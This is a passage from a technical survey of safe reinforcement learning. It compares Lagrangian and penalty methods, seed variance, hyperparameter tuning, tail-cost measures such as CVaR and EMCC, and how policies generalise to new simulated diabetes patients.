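The main argument for constraints is more about making the designer's job easier than about producing a better policy. Tomilin and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Roy and colleagues for the view that desired behaviour is often easier to express as a constraint than as a reward. A constraint spares the designer from balancing performance against safety by hand, as a penalty requires, because the agent finds the balance itself. Engineers can also discuss what a limit of 25 unsafe steps means, whereas a λ of 2.31 means nothing outside the task and algorithm that produced it.

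A constraint saves less work than it seems to, because someone still has to design a cost function, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue can be as hard as designing a reward. The cost limit can also be arbitrary. Spoor and colleagues observe that people often choose it without considering how restrictive it is for the task.

The clearest example of a learned multiplier doing better comes from a simulated nuclear power plant. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to follow changes in electricity demand while keeping two temperatures within bounds. Each temperature has its own multiplier, λ, which starts at zero, rises while the agent violates that bound and never falls. This prevents the oscillation seen in ordinary Lagrangian methods, but a λ that rises too far stays too high.

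The experiment compared this method with PPO under five fixed weights, using 30 test episodes. The score is the reward for following demand minus the number of violations.

| Weight on violations | Share of time in violation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.15% | −252 |
| 0.1 | 37% | −1,600 |
| 0.2 | 9.2% | −746 |
| 0.3 | 0.39% | −262 |
| 0.4 | 0.33% | −258 |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | −273 |

The learned weights beat all five fixed ones on both measures. The advantage over 0.1 and 0.2 is very large, but those weights were too small. Against 0.4, the difference is only 0.18 percentage points in violations and less than 3 per cent in score, and Sun and colleagues don't report the spread between training runs for either figure. Trying five fixed weights was therefore enough to bring the penalised baseline close to the learned result.

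The comparison also appears to have used the same fixed weight for both temperatures, while the learned method could set a separate weight for each. Testing the fixed penalty fully would mean trying pairs of weights. A sweep as fine as that of Spoor and colleagues would need 625 combinations for two constraints and 15,625 for three, while a Lagrangian method adds only one multiplier per constraint.

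## How much do seeds and tuning change the ranking?

The rankings in benchmarks such as Safety Gym and CRAX depend on a handful of training runs per method and on the settings researchers chose. A ranking based on too few runs is partly luck. Unequal tuning also biases the ranking towards whichever method was tuned more, and extra runs don't correct that.

### Why identical runs end far apart

The seed determines the network's starting weights, the layout of each episode and the random part of the robot's actions. Small differences can grow because the policy collects its own training data. A robot that happens to reach the goal early learns from the reward and heads for the goal more often. One that hits several hazards first may learn to keep still, and then it collects no data that would teach it to move.

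Reusing a seed doesn't always reproduce a run. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained the same method twice on a simulated racing task, with the same settings and the same five seeds. Over the last ten rounds of training, one seed averaged a cost of 32.6 the first time and 12.1 the second, with a limit of 25. On another level of the task, they compared five pairs of identically configured runs. Returns within a pair differed by up to 47 per cent, and in four of the pairs one run's cost was at some point more than double the other's. A common cause of such differences is that graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

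Studies therefore average over several seeds and give a confidence interval for the average. The usual 95 per cent interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where x̄ is the average of the n runs and s is their standard deviation. The factor t allows for the fact that a few runs give a poor estimate of s. It is 4.3 for three runs, 2.8 for five and 2.1 for 20. If someone repeated the whole study many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true average over all possible seeds.

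In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked like results from different algorithms.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommended two tools for small numbers of runs. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, so a single extreme run has less influence. A bootstrap interval shows how much the average varies when the runs are redrawn thousands of times, with repeats allowed. The interquartile mean suits reward better than cost, because it discards the runs with the highest costs.

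### What a 15 per cent gain from three seeds is worth

Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight methods in CRAX with 20 seeds on every Level 1 task and measured how the confidence interval narrowed as they added seeds. Averaged over the methods and over reward and cost, its half-width was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, and then shrank slowly. With ten seeds, it was about 5 per cent on Goal and Circle but 30 per cent on Push, Lift and Pathway. The hardest tasks stayed near 30 per cent even with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

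Suppose a paper reports an average return of 100 for the baseline and 115 for its new method. If each interval has a half-width of h, written as a fraction of the mean, the half-width for the gain is roughly

$$\sqrt{(100h)^2 + (115h)^2}.$$

| Seeds per method | Half-width of each average | Range for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3, typical task | 40% | −46 to +76 |
| 5, typical task | 22% | −19 to +49 |
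| 10, hard task | 30% | −31 to +61 |
| 10, easy task | 5% | +7 to +23 |

With three seeds, the data are consistent with the new method being either far better or far worse than the baseline. A test that pools the spread of both methods would narrow the range to about 39 points either way, if the intervals follow the usual formula, but the range would still include zero. By this calculation, each method's interval would need a half-width below about 10 per cent to distinguish a gain of 15 from zero.

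A narrow interval from three seeds doesn't show that a result is reliable. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

Some of the wins in CRAX are therefore little better than chance. P3O won Pathway at Level 1 with a return of 9,137 against 9,095 for PPOSauté. That gap is less than half a per cent, while the uncertainty with ten seeds on that task is about 30 per cent. On Goal at Level 1, FOCOPS had an 8 per cent higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but lost because its cost was 25.1 rather than 24.9, a difference too small to detect with ten seeds.

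The difference in cost between constrained and unconstrained methods is often much larger than this noise, such as the ninefold gap between PPO and FOCOPS on Push at Level 1. The overall Safety Gym averages are more reliable than the three-seed result for any one setting, since each average combines 54 runs across 18 settings.

### One setting that reverses the order

PPO's clip setting, ε, limits how far one update can move the policy. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and A the estimate of how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO maximises the average of

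$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

PPO's objective stops increasing once an update has made a good action 30 per cent more likely if ε = 0.3, or 10 per cent more likely if ε = 0.1.

CRAX took its value of 0.3 from a software library whose developers had tuned that value for unconstrained walking and running. Tomilin and colleagues then varied this setting and others one at a time, training for 300 million steps with three seeds. The table gives the returns on Push at Level 1. The entropy weight sets the size of a bonus for random actions. FOCOPS has no clip setting.

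| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (clip 0.3, entropy weight 0.005) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip 0.2 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 66.7 | – |
| Clip 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | – |
| Entropy weight 0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| Entropy weight 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

FOCOPS had the highest return with the original settings, but lowering the clip to 0.1 put the other three methods well ahead. Three seeds are few for this task, but the returns of all three methods roughly doubled or tripled, which is unlikely to be chance. FOCOPS also improved, reaching 71.2, when Tomilin and colleagues relaxed its limit on policy changes and trained it for 500 million steps. With three seeds, that is too close to 81 to say which method is best after tuning.

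The entropy rows also show that identical settings don't make a test fair, because the shared setting can change which method ranks first. With no entropy bonus, FOCOPS earned at least five times as much reward as any of the other three methods, but with a bonus weight of 0.02, it earned less than half as much as any of them.

Tuning generally affected how much return a method earned within the cost limit much more than whether it came close to the limit. The costs of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit on Goal and Push in all but one configuration, probably because these methods adjust their weight on cost in response to the measured cost. On Reach, however, PPO-Lagrangian's cost rose to 32.0 without an entropy bonus, and P3O's rose to 49.8 with a low learning rate.

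Tuning also changes how much return a safe method appears to give up. In the main CRAX comparison on Push at Level 1, PPO had a return of 64.5 and PPO-Lagrangian had 26.6. With the lower clip, PPO-Lagrangian's return rose to 81.2. A paper that tuned only PPO-Lagrangian could accurately report 26 per cent more return than PPO at about a ninth of the constraint cost. The sweep didn't include unconstrained PPO, which might have gained just as much from the lower clip.

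### When a paper tunes only its own method

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found the same sensitivity in ordinary reinforcement learning. On one robot task, changing the clip setting alone could make PPO succeed or fail. A setting's worst value did about as well as its best in only seven of 126 combinations of setting, algorithm and task. Yet many researchers tune only two or three settings.

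If researchers tune their own method but leave the baseline at its default settings, the reported gain combines the effect of the new idea with the effect of tuning. Readers can't separate the two without results for a similarly tuned baseline.

Tuning on the same seeds used to report results adds a second bias. For example, ten settings might all have a true return of 100, with a standard error of 10 for each three-run average, close to what a half-width of 40 per cent implies. The best of the ten averages would then be about 115 by luck alone, and only a test on new seeds would reveal that the 15 per cent gain isn't real. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, although this doesn't correct for a badly tuned baseline.

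Tuning the baseline properly need not take much compute. In one set of tests, automated searches limited to ten full training runs could match or beat the best run from a sweep of 125. The searches varied in reliability, and some failed to find good settings on one of the two tasks.

### A gain that disappeared with a matched baseline

Tetteh and Fleming show how much baseline settings can matter. They extend PPO-Lagrangian with CLIP, a neural network that scores how well an image matches a sentence, to test whether these scores could warn the agent before a collision. During training, CLIP compares images of the car with descriptions of safe driving and of imminent crashes. The safe-driving score adds a bonus to the reward, and the crash score enters the update of λ.

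The racing experiment compares the new method with two versions of PPO-Lagrangian. The matched version uses the same number of network updates per round (40) and the same starting λ (0.001) as the new method. The unmatched version uses ten updates and starts λ at zero. An episode counts as catastrophic if its cost is more than four times the limit of 25.

| Method | Seeds | Catastrophic episodes | Average cost |
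|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian with CLIP | 5 | 8.0% | 22.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, matched | 2 | 2.5% | 10.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, unmatched | 3 | 18.3% | 108.6 |

CLIP appears to cut catastrophes by more than half compared with the unmatched baseline, but to triple them compared with the matched one. Tetteh and Fleming checked the costs with a permutation test, which measures how often a random relabelling of the runs would favour the new method at least as strongly. The result was 1.8 per cent for the unmatched baseline, the lowest value possible with groups of five and three runs, and 90 per cent for the matched one. A result can therefore be statistically significant merely because the baseline had different settings.

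The matched baseline had only two seeds, too few to prove that CLIP makes driving more dangerous. In a separate test of the CLIP version and five other methods, no car completed even the first of the track's seven stages, and the methods with low costs had mostly driven less. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the racing comparison is not useful for judging safety.

They also tested the method on three levels of MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and on a simpler task in which a car avoids puddles and a moving box. Higher levels of MetaDrive have denser traffic and larger maps. The baseline is PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP.

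| Task | Runs per method | Catastrophic episodes, baseline | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Puddles | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The only gain that survived was on MetaDrive Hard, where CLIP lowered the catastrophe rate for nine of ten seeds. The size of that gain is uncertain, because a second set of five runs with the same configuration had a catastrophe rate of 27.6 per cent, just four points below the baseline. Pooling both sets gives 22.1 per cent, which would cut the improvement from 12.2 points to 9.5. Some of the improvement may also come from cars that barely moved. With CLIP, 28.6 per cent of episodes had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2 per cent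 for the baseline.

The increase on Easy is based on only three runs per method. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so a one-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, however large the difference.

### How many runs would be enough?

Jordan, White and colleagues (*Position*, 2024) argue that most researchers lack the computing power to produce a reliable benchmark ranking. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic problems, which gave them nearly exact averages. They then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 1,000 studies of each size, and checked how often bootstrap intervals contained the right answer.

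When every problem counted equally, the confidence intervals were reliable only with at least 100 seeds for each algorithm on each problem. Resampling a few runs can't reveal rare failures that none of them included. Even at 100 seeds, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Many highly cited papers use one, three or five seeds, so meeting this standard would take at least 20 to 50 times more computation.

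That standard applies to ranking several algorithms by an overall score. Jordan and colleagues also found that algorithms are easier to tell apart when their performance differs greatly, and that testing on more problems reduces the uncertainty. Both findings support the claim that constrained methods have lower costs than unconstrained PPO, because that claim rests on large differences across many tasks. They give much less support to rankings among the constrained methods.

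Their second objection is that a benchmark can show that an algorithm worked without showing why. They recommend adding small, controlled experiments on how it works. Tetteh and Fleming did one without any new training, by recalculating λ from their training records with CLIP's contribution removed. Across 189 runs, λ never changed by more than 0.00036, so CLIP's effect on λ can't explain the gain on MetaDrive Hard.

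Faster simulators weaken the objection that running more seeds takes too much computing time. CRAX runs on a graphics processor and reaches 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium on three comparable tasks. Tomilin and colleagues say their full evaluation takes two weeks on one processor and would take close to a year with the older software. Running it with 100 seeds instead of ten would take about 20 weeks, or two weeks on ten processors, which a well-funded laboratory could manage.

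The saving applies only to tasks that someone has rebuilt for such hardware. Tetteh and Fleming's racing simulator ran at about 15 steps per second, so a run of a million steps took around 20 hours. At that speed, 100 seeds of a single method would need about 2,000 hours of processor time.

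## What does average cost hide?

Running more seeds makes the average cost more precise, but it doesn't show how much individual episodes vary around that average. Nearly every comparison so far scores a policy by its expected cost, which lets low-cost episodes offset ones far above the limit. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated safety in CRAX only by expected cost, so even the largest benchmark's results don't show how costly the worst episodes were.

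### Measures of the worst episodes

Suppose two policies each drive ten episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25. Policy A has costs of 20, 21, 22, 22, 23, 23, 24, 24, 25 and 26. Policy B has seven episodes with no cost and three with costs of 10, 60 and 130. Both meet the limit on average, and B has the lower mean.

The 90 per cent quantile is the lowest cost that at least 90 per cent of episodes stay at or below. With ten episodes, that is the ninth-lowest cost, which is 25 for A and 60 for B. B's quantile would still be 60 if its worst episode had cost 1,000 instead of 130.

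Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does respond to such an episode, because it is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. For the worst 20 per cent, it is 25.5 for A and 95 for B. Training programs can use an equivalent formula that needs no sorting, where C is the cost of an episode:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big(\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ C-\nu)\big]\Big).$$

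For B, the minimum occurs at ν = 60. Only the worst episode exceeds 60, by 70, so the average excess over ten episodes is 7. Dividing by 0.2 gives 35, and adding 60 gives 95 again.

Seventy per cent of B's episodes incur no cost at all, compared with none of A's, so B has the higher probability of a fully safe episode.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which measures how long violations last during training. They divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, then take the largest value in each batch of training episodes and average over the batches. Suppose the ten episodes came in two batches of five, with longest runs of 3 and 5 steps for A, and 40 and 110 steps for B. EMCC is then (0.003 + 0.005)/2 = 0.004 for A and (0.04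 + 0.11)/2 = 0.075 for B.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 23 | 20 |
| 90% quantile | 25 | 60 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 25.5 | 95 |
| Fully safe episodes | 0% | 70% |
| EMCC | 0.004 | 0.075 |

B is better on two measures and A on three. B is the better choice if a single unsafe step means a crash, while A is better if brief contact is harmless and the damage comes from long exposure.

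### A lower mean with a worse tail

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reported quantiles alongside means for a simplified Goal task. The hazard is fixed near the goal, the robot starts at a random position, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. The figures below are for the Car robot with a cost limit of 20, and come from episodes recorded during training. Every method is built on TRPO, and the first row is plain TRPO. CVaR-Lagrangian tries to limit the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes.

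| Method | Return | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (unconstrained) | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52.00 | 68.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51.00 | 64.07 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53.00 | 73.00 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48.00 | 83.00 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 39.00 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CPO and PID-Lagrangian both had a lower mean cost than the unconstrained baseline but a higher 99 per cent quantile. PID-Lagrangian cut the mean by 31 per cent but raised the quantile by 22 per cent. Judged by mean cost alone, it would rank as the safest of the three methods that constrain expected cost.

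A 99 per cent quantile depends on very few episodes, and Sootla and colleagues give no spread for it, so the gap between 68 and 73 may be noise. They also set the limit at roughly the average cost of plain TRPO. The baseline already met that limit, so the constraint put little pressure on these methods to change their behaviour, in the tail or elsewhere.

In their Reacher task, a robot arm must stay out of an unsafe region, and here the limit does bind. Plain TRPO had a mean cost of 18.15 against a limit of 10, and a 99 per cent quantile of 19.36. All the constrained methods lowered both figures. CPO reduced the quantile to 13.18 and PID-Lagrangian reduced it to 10.94, so constraining the mean can shrink the tail. Only Sauté brought the quantile within the limit, at 9.12.

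### How Sauté spends a budget

Sauté treats the cost limit as a budget for each single episode and adds the unspent fraction, z, to what the agent observes. In the version Sootla and colleagues ran, which doesn't discount costs, z starts at 1 and follows

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c(s_t, a_t)}{d}, \qquad \tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } z_t \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0.\end{cases}$$

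With a limit of 20, five unsafe steps reduce z, the fraction of the budget left, to 0.75, and twenty reduce it to zero. After the twenty-first, the agent receives −n at every remaining step instead of its ordinary reward. Any standard algorithm can train on this altered task without a Lagrange multiplier. Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite, the optimal policy never exceeds the budget, provided that some policy can stay within it, but n has to be finite in a real run.

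An ordinary policy has no input showing how much of its budget it has used, so the extra input, z, provides this. Sootla and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn on a double pendulum, a jointed pole that the agent must balance while avoiding certain angles. Without the penalty, the agent behaved much like plain TRPO. Without z, it left much of the budget unused and earned much less return, apparently because it had to be cautious all the time. On a single pendulum, removing z did little harm. All test episodes started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget followed almost the same course each time.

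The double pendulum also shows how constraining average cost produces a tail of high-cost episodes, even when the physics is deterministic. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian learned to favour return from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost was within the limit, but some episodes were about as costly as plain TRPO's.

### Why Sauté did so much worse in CRAX

In CRAX, the PPO version of Sauté met the limit in only 25 per cent of the settings, falling from three of eight tasks at Level 1 to one of eight at Level 3. Sauté's stricter aim of keeping every episode within budget can't explain this, because a policy that kept every episode within a budget of 25 would also average at most 25 and pass CRAX's test.

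The size of the penalty is the best-supported explanation. As the section on penalties described, a larger penalty sharply cut the cost on the easiest Goal task but also greatly reduced the return. With a penalty of 1, the cost was close to that of unconstrained PPO. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of high-cost outliers, but values of 10,000 and above brought some back, which they attribute to numerical problems.

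The tasks also differ. Sootla and colleagues kept the hazard fixed because a random layout might make it impossible to stay within the budget. Episodes in CRAX's Goal task don't end when the robot reaches the goal, so it keeps meeting hazards. If the CRAX version follows the original design, an untrained robot that exhausts its budget in the first 100 of 1,000 steps gets the same penalty for the other 900 whatever it does, so it learns nothing about avoiding hazards from those steps.

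Tuning and the base algorithm may matter too. For the Goal tasks, Sootla and colleagues tuned Sauté but left plain TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO at their default settings. They tested Sauté with PPO only on the single pendulum, where it worked. No experiment separates these causes, so Sauté's near-zero tail on Car Goal is evidence about one tuned system on one fairly easy task.

### Counting only the clean episodes

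For tasks where any cost means a catastrophe, *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) aims for zero cost instead of setting a cost allowance, and uses two measures to match. Safety probability is the share of episodes with no cost. Safe reward is the average return when every episode with any cost is given a return of zero. If policy B from the invented example earned 30 in each episode, its safe reward would be 21, while policy A's would be zero.

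A cost limit of zero causes problems for existing methods. The Lagrange multiplier λ decreases only when the cost is below the limit, and cost cannot be negative, so λ can never decrease. CPO can spend much of training on its recovery steps, which ignore reward.

SB-TRPO, the method Wagner and colleagues propose, asks each update for only part of the available reduction in cost:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le J_C(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big),$$

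where c*ₖ is the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region and β is 0.75 in the main experiments. If the current cost is 40 and the best reachable cost is 32, the new policy must get down to 34, and the update can use its remaining freedom to raise the return. In practice, the algorithm estimates one step that would most improve return and another that would most reduce cost, then blends them with just enough weight on cost to meet the requirement.

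Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten established constrained methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and a cost limit of zero for all ten. The table shows some of the results for the Point robot on the hardest level of Goal. The last column is calculated from the two before it, as the average cost divided by the share of unsafe episodes.

| Method | Safe reward | Safety probability | Average cost | Average cost of an unsafe episode |
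|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 68% | 18 | 56 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 47% | 42 | 79 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 79% | 17 | 81 |
| CPO | −1.3 | 86% | 9.3 | 66 |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 | 88% | 8.7 | 73 |
| P3O | −0.02 | 64% | 36 | 100 |
| FOCOPS | 2.2 | 34% | 88 | 133 |

CPO and C-TRPO would easily meet the customary average-cost limit of 25, yet about one in eight of their episodes was unsafe, and those episodes had an average cost of around 70. They were also the safest methods in the study on this task, and their negative returns mean that the robot tended to move away from the goal. FOCOPS had the highest safe reward even though two thirds of its episodes were unsafe, so safe reward can't replace a direct measure of safety. Safety probability measures how often episodes are unsafe but not how severely, since an episode with one unsafe step counts the same as one with 500.

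Established methods did better on easier tasks. On Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot must keep below a speed limit, FOCOPS and CPO completed essentially every episode safely, with safe rewards of 970 and 880. SB-TRPO was just as safe, with a safe reward of 860.

Part of SB-TRPO's lead on Goal comes from holding the other methods to a cost limit of zero. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15, C-TRPO's safe reward rose from −2.2 to 1.2 and its safety probability fell from 88 to 66 per cent, both within a standard deviation of SB-TRPO's results. On Car Circle, C-TRPO's safe reward rose from 0.54 to 11, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that a looser limit made policies less safe on the easier tasks without substantially improving rewards. That statement fits Swimmer Velocity much better, where CPO's safety probability dropped from 99 per cent to 0.1 per cent,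 meaning that almost every episode contained some speeding.

Wagner and colleagues also chose β after a small search on these tasks but left the established methods at their default settings. Their tables have no unconstrained baseline. On the harder tasks, SB-TRPO offers a better compromise between reward and safety than most of its rivals, but nearly a third of its Goal episodes were unsafe. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when deploying a policy trained this way.

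### How long violations last during training

Eckel and colleagues applied EMCC to two on-policy methods, which learn only from data the current policy collects, and three off-policy methods, which also reuse older data. The off-policy methods all extend SAC. SAC-LB replaces the multiplier with a penalty that rises steeply near the limit, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes instead of the average across all episodes.

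They split training into thirds and, in each third, averaged over the 10 per cent of batches with the longest violations. The values below, for the early, middle and late thirds, come from three seeds. A value of 0.97 means the longest unbroken violation filled 97 per cent of an episode.

| Method | Type | Hopper Velocity | Point Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | On-policy | 0.85, 0.46, 0.24 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.39 |
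| CPO | On-policy | 0.79, 0.31, 0.18 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.19 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Off-policy | 0.61, 0.94, 0.97 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.10 |
| SAC-LB | Off-policy | 0.76, 0.84, 0.90 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.12 |
| WCSAC | Off-policy | 0.69, 0.42, 0.54 | 0.47, 0.48, 0.34 |

Eckel and colleagues conclude that violations get shorter over training with on-policy methods, while off-policy methods show no clear trend and sometimes get worse. The Hopper results fit that conclusion well. On Goal, however, the on-policy values barely changed, and SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-LB had much lower values throughout.

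The calculation also treats the two groups differently, because an on-policy batch contained 10 or 20 episodes and an off-policy batch only one. For on-policy methods, it takes the worst episode in each batch and then the worst tenth of batches. With ten episodes per batch, that covers about the worst 1 per cent of episodes if episodes are independent, whereas the off-policy figure covers the worst 10 per cent. This inflates the on-policy values. It may partly explain the low off-policy values on Goal, but the off-policy values on Hopper were high despite it.

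EMCC is most informative when other measures score two methods equally or rank them in the opposite order. In the hardest version of Circle2D, a small task that Eckel and colleagues designed, a point moves for 50 steps towards the centre of a forbidden disc and has to stop at the edge. CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate over training, 0.11, and WCSAC's final policy was far safer, with an average cost of 0.01 against 8.28 for CPO. But in the last third of training, EMCC was 0.50 for WCSAC and 0.20 for CPO. CPO might therefore be the better choice for training on real equipment that tolerates brief contact but not long exposure.

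A low EMCC can also be a bad sign. In three of the four versions of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest late values, around 0.2, because it had learned to take the shortest route, straight through the forbidden zone. Every episode included about nine unsafe steps out of 50, against a limit of five. Eckel and colleagues point out that the average cost immediately reveals such a policy, so the two measures need to be read together.

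### Which constraint should a method answer for?

CPO and PID-Lagrangian both met the limit in the Car Goal experiment, which applied to mean cost. Criticising their tails means judging them by a requirement they were not given. A designer who cares about the tail can put it in the constraint. CVaR-Lagrangian did this with the same base algorithm and cut the 99 per cent quantile from 68 to 39. The mean is also the right target for some costs. Wagner and colleagues accept expected-cost limits for things like battery use and wear, where a day of light use makes up for a day of heavy use.

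The objection to average cost is that a person hit by the robot gains nothing from its safer episodes. Sootla and colleagues give the example of a car that stays in its lane only on average. Few users of a safe method would choose average cost if asked which outcomes worried them. They get it because it is the standard formulation and the easiest to optimise.

Constraining the tail instead of the mean doesn't guarantee that a method will stay within the limit. WCSAC had a limit of 25 on the average cost of its worst half of episodes, but that average was 140, 73 and 76 on the three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. CVaR-Lagrangian's quantile was 39, still almost twice the limit of 20. Tail constraints are also harder to learn from, since only a small share of the episodes carries information about the tail.

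The defence therefore works for the algorithm but not for the broader claim that it is safer than the baseline. It is fair to say that PID-Lagrangian meets a limit on expected cost on Car Goal, but not that it is safer, because its worst episodes were at least as bad as the baseline's. Checking the broader claim would require no further training. In CRAX, for example, 128 test episodes for each of ten seeds give 1,280 episodes per method in each setting. About 13 of those lie beyond the 99 per cent quantile, which is enough for a rough estimate of the tail, though they come from only ten separately trained policies.

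## Does safety learned in training hold when conditions change?

The benchmarks so far mostly test a policy in the simulator that trained it, with new random layouts but the same physics. A policy in real use will meet different physics, and meeting the cost limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it there. The expected cost J_C depends on both the policy and P, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. Training brings J_C under the limit for one P, but if P changes, the same policy reaches different states and its cost can exceed the limit.

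Suppose a robot passes a hazard ten times per episode, slips into it on one pass in ten, and spends 25 steps inside after each slip. If each step inside has a cost of 1, the expected cost per episode is 25, exactly at the limit. On a smoother floor the robot slips on three passes in ten, and the expected cost rises to 75. A policy that takes a long detour would have zero cost on either floor, but training doesn't favour it, because it earns less return and the shorter route already meets the limit. Maximising return tends to push the cost up to the limit, which leaves no margin for a change in conditions.

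A standard bound does cover small changes. If the probabilities of the next state shift by at most ε in total variation for every state and action, and each step costs at most 1, then

$$\big|J_C^{P'}(\pi) - J_C^{P}(\pi)\big| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the right side is 99, almost the largest discounted cost possible. A shift of one percentage point per step therefore makes the bound useless, although the actual change in cost may be much smaller.

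The dynamics may change after training, as when a robot carries a heavier load or a medical controller treats a different patient. Even if the dynamics stay the same, the observations may be wrong, so the policy picks an action suited to the wrong state. Moving from simulation to hardware usually brings both problems, along with delays, wear and other effects missing from the simulator.

### One training patient, nine new ones

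The most detailed recent test of changed dynamics uses simulated people with diabetes. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight constrained methods to train agents that recommend insulin doses and meals every five minutes. There were nine groups of patients, covering three age groups (children, adolescents and adults) and three kinds of diabetes and treatment (type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one). Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb food, and the agent can't observe either.

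For each group, Kwon and colleagues trained every method on a single patient for 5 million steps, in episodes of one simulated day. They then tested the policies on nine other patients for seven days, using three seeds. They report time in range (the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL) and a clinical risk index. The index is zero at about 112 mg/dL, close to 8 at either edge of the range, and 18 at 54 mg/dL, where low glucose becomes severe.

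The table also includes three methods not described earlier. RCPO is another Lagrangian method. PCPO and CUP first improve the return and then project the policy back towards the limit.

| Method | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.28% | 76.73% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.36% | 77.70% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
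| FOCOPS | 88.08% | 75.42% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.94% | 74.50% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.29% | 75.20% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 82.98% | 74.09% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.79% | 74.43% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74% | 38.75% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven of the eight methods lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on new patients. With CPO, patients spent 5.6 hours a day outside the range, up from 3.1. PCPO did badly on both sets of patients, so its slight improvement on the new ones reflects failed training and isn't evidence of robustness.

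The longer test episodes don't explain the drop, because the figures for the training patient also come from seven-day episodes. But the new patients may be harder to treat. The study didn't train policies directly on those patients, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from their difficulty. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Averaging the appendix's results for each diabetes type gives 80.0 per cent for CPO and 78.8 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian on new patients, which would make the losses about 7 points instead of 10.

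Kwon and colleagues describe the drop as a failure of safety constraints. Their examples of safety requirements are a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5. The seven working methods met both on the training patient and neither on new patients. But the constraint in training was a limit of 100 on a separate cost function, and the main results report the clinical measures instead of that cost. The experiment shows that treatment got worse, which is what matters to a patient, but it doesn't directly show how often the policies exceeded their cost limit.

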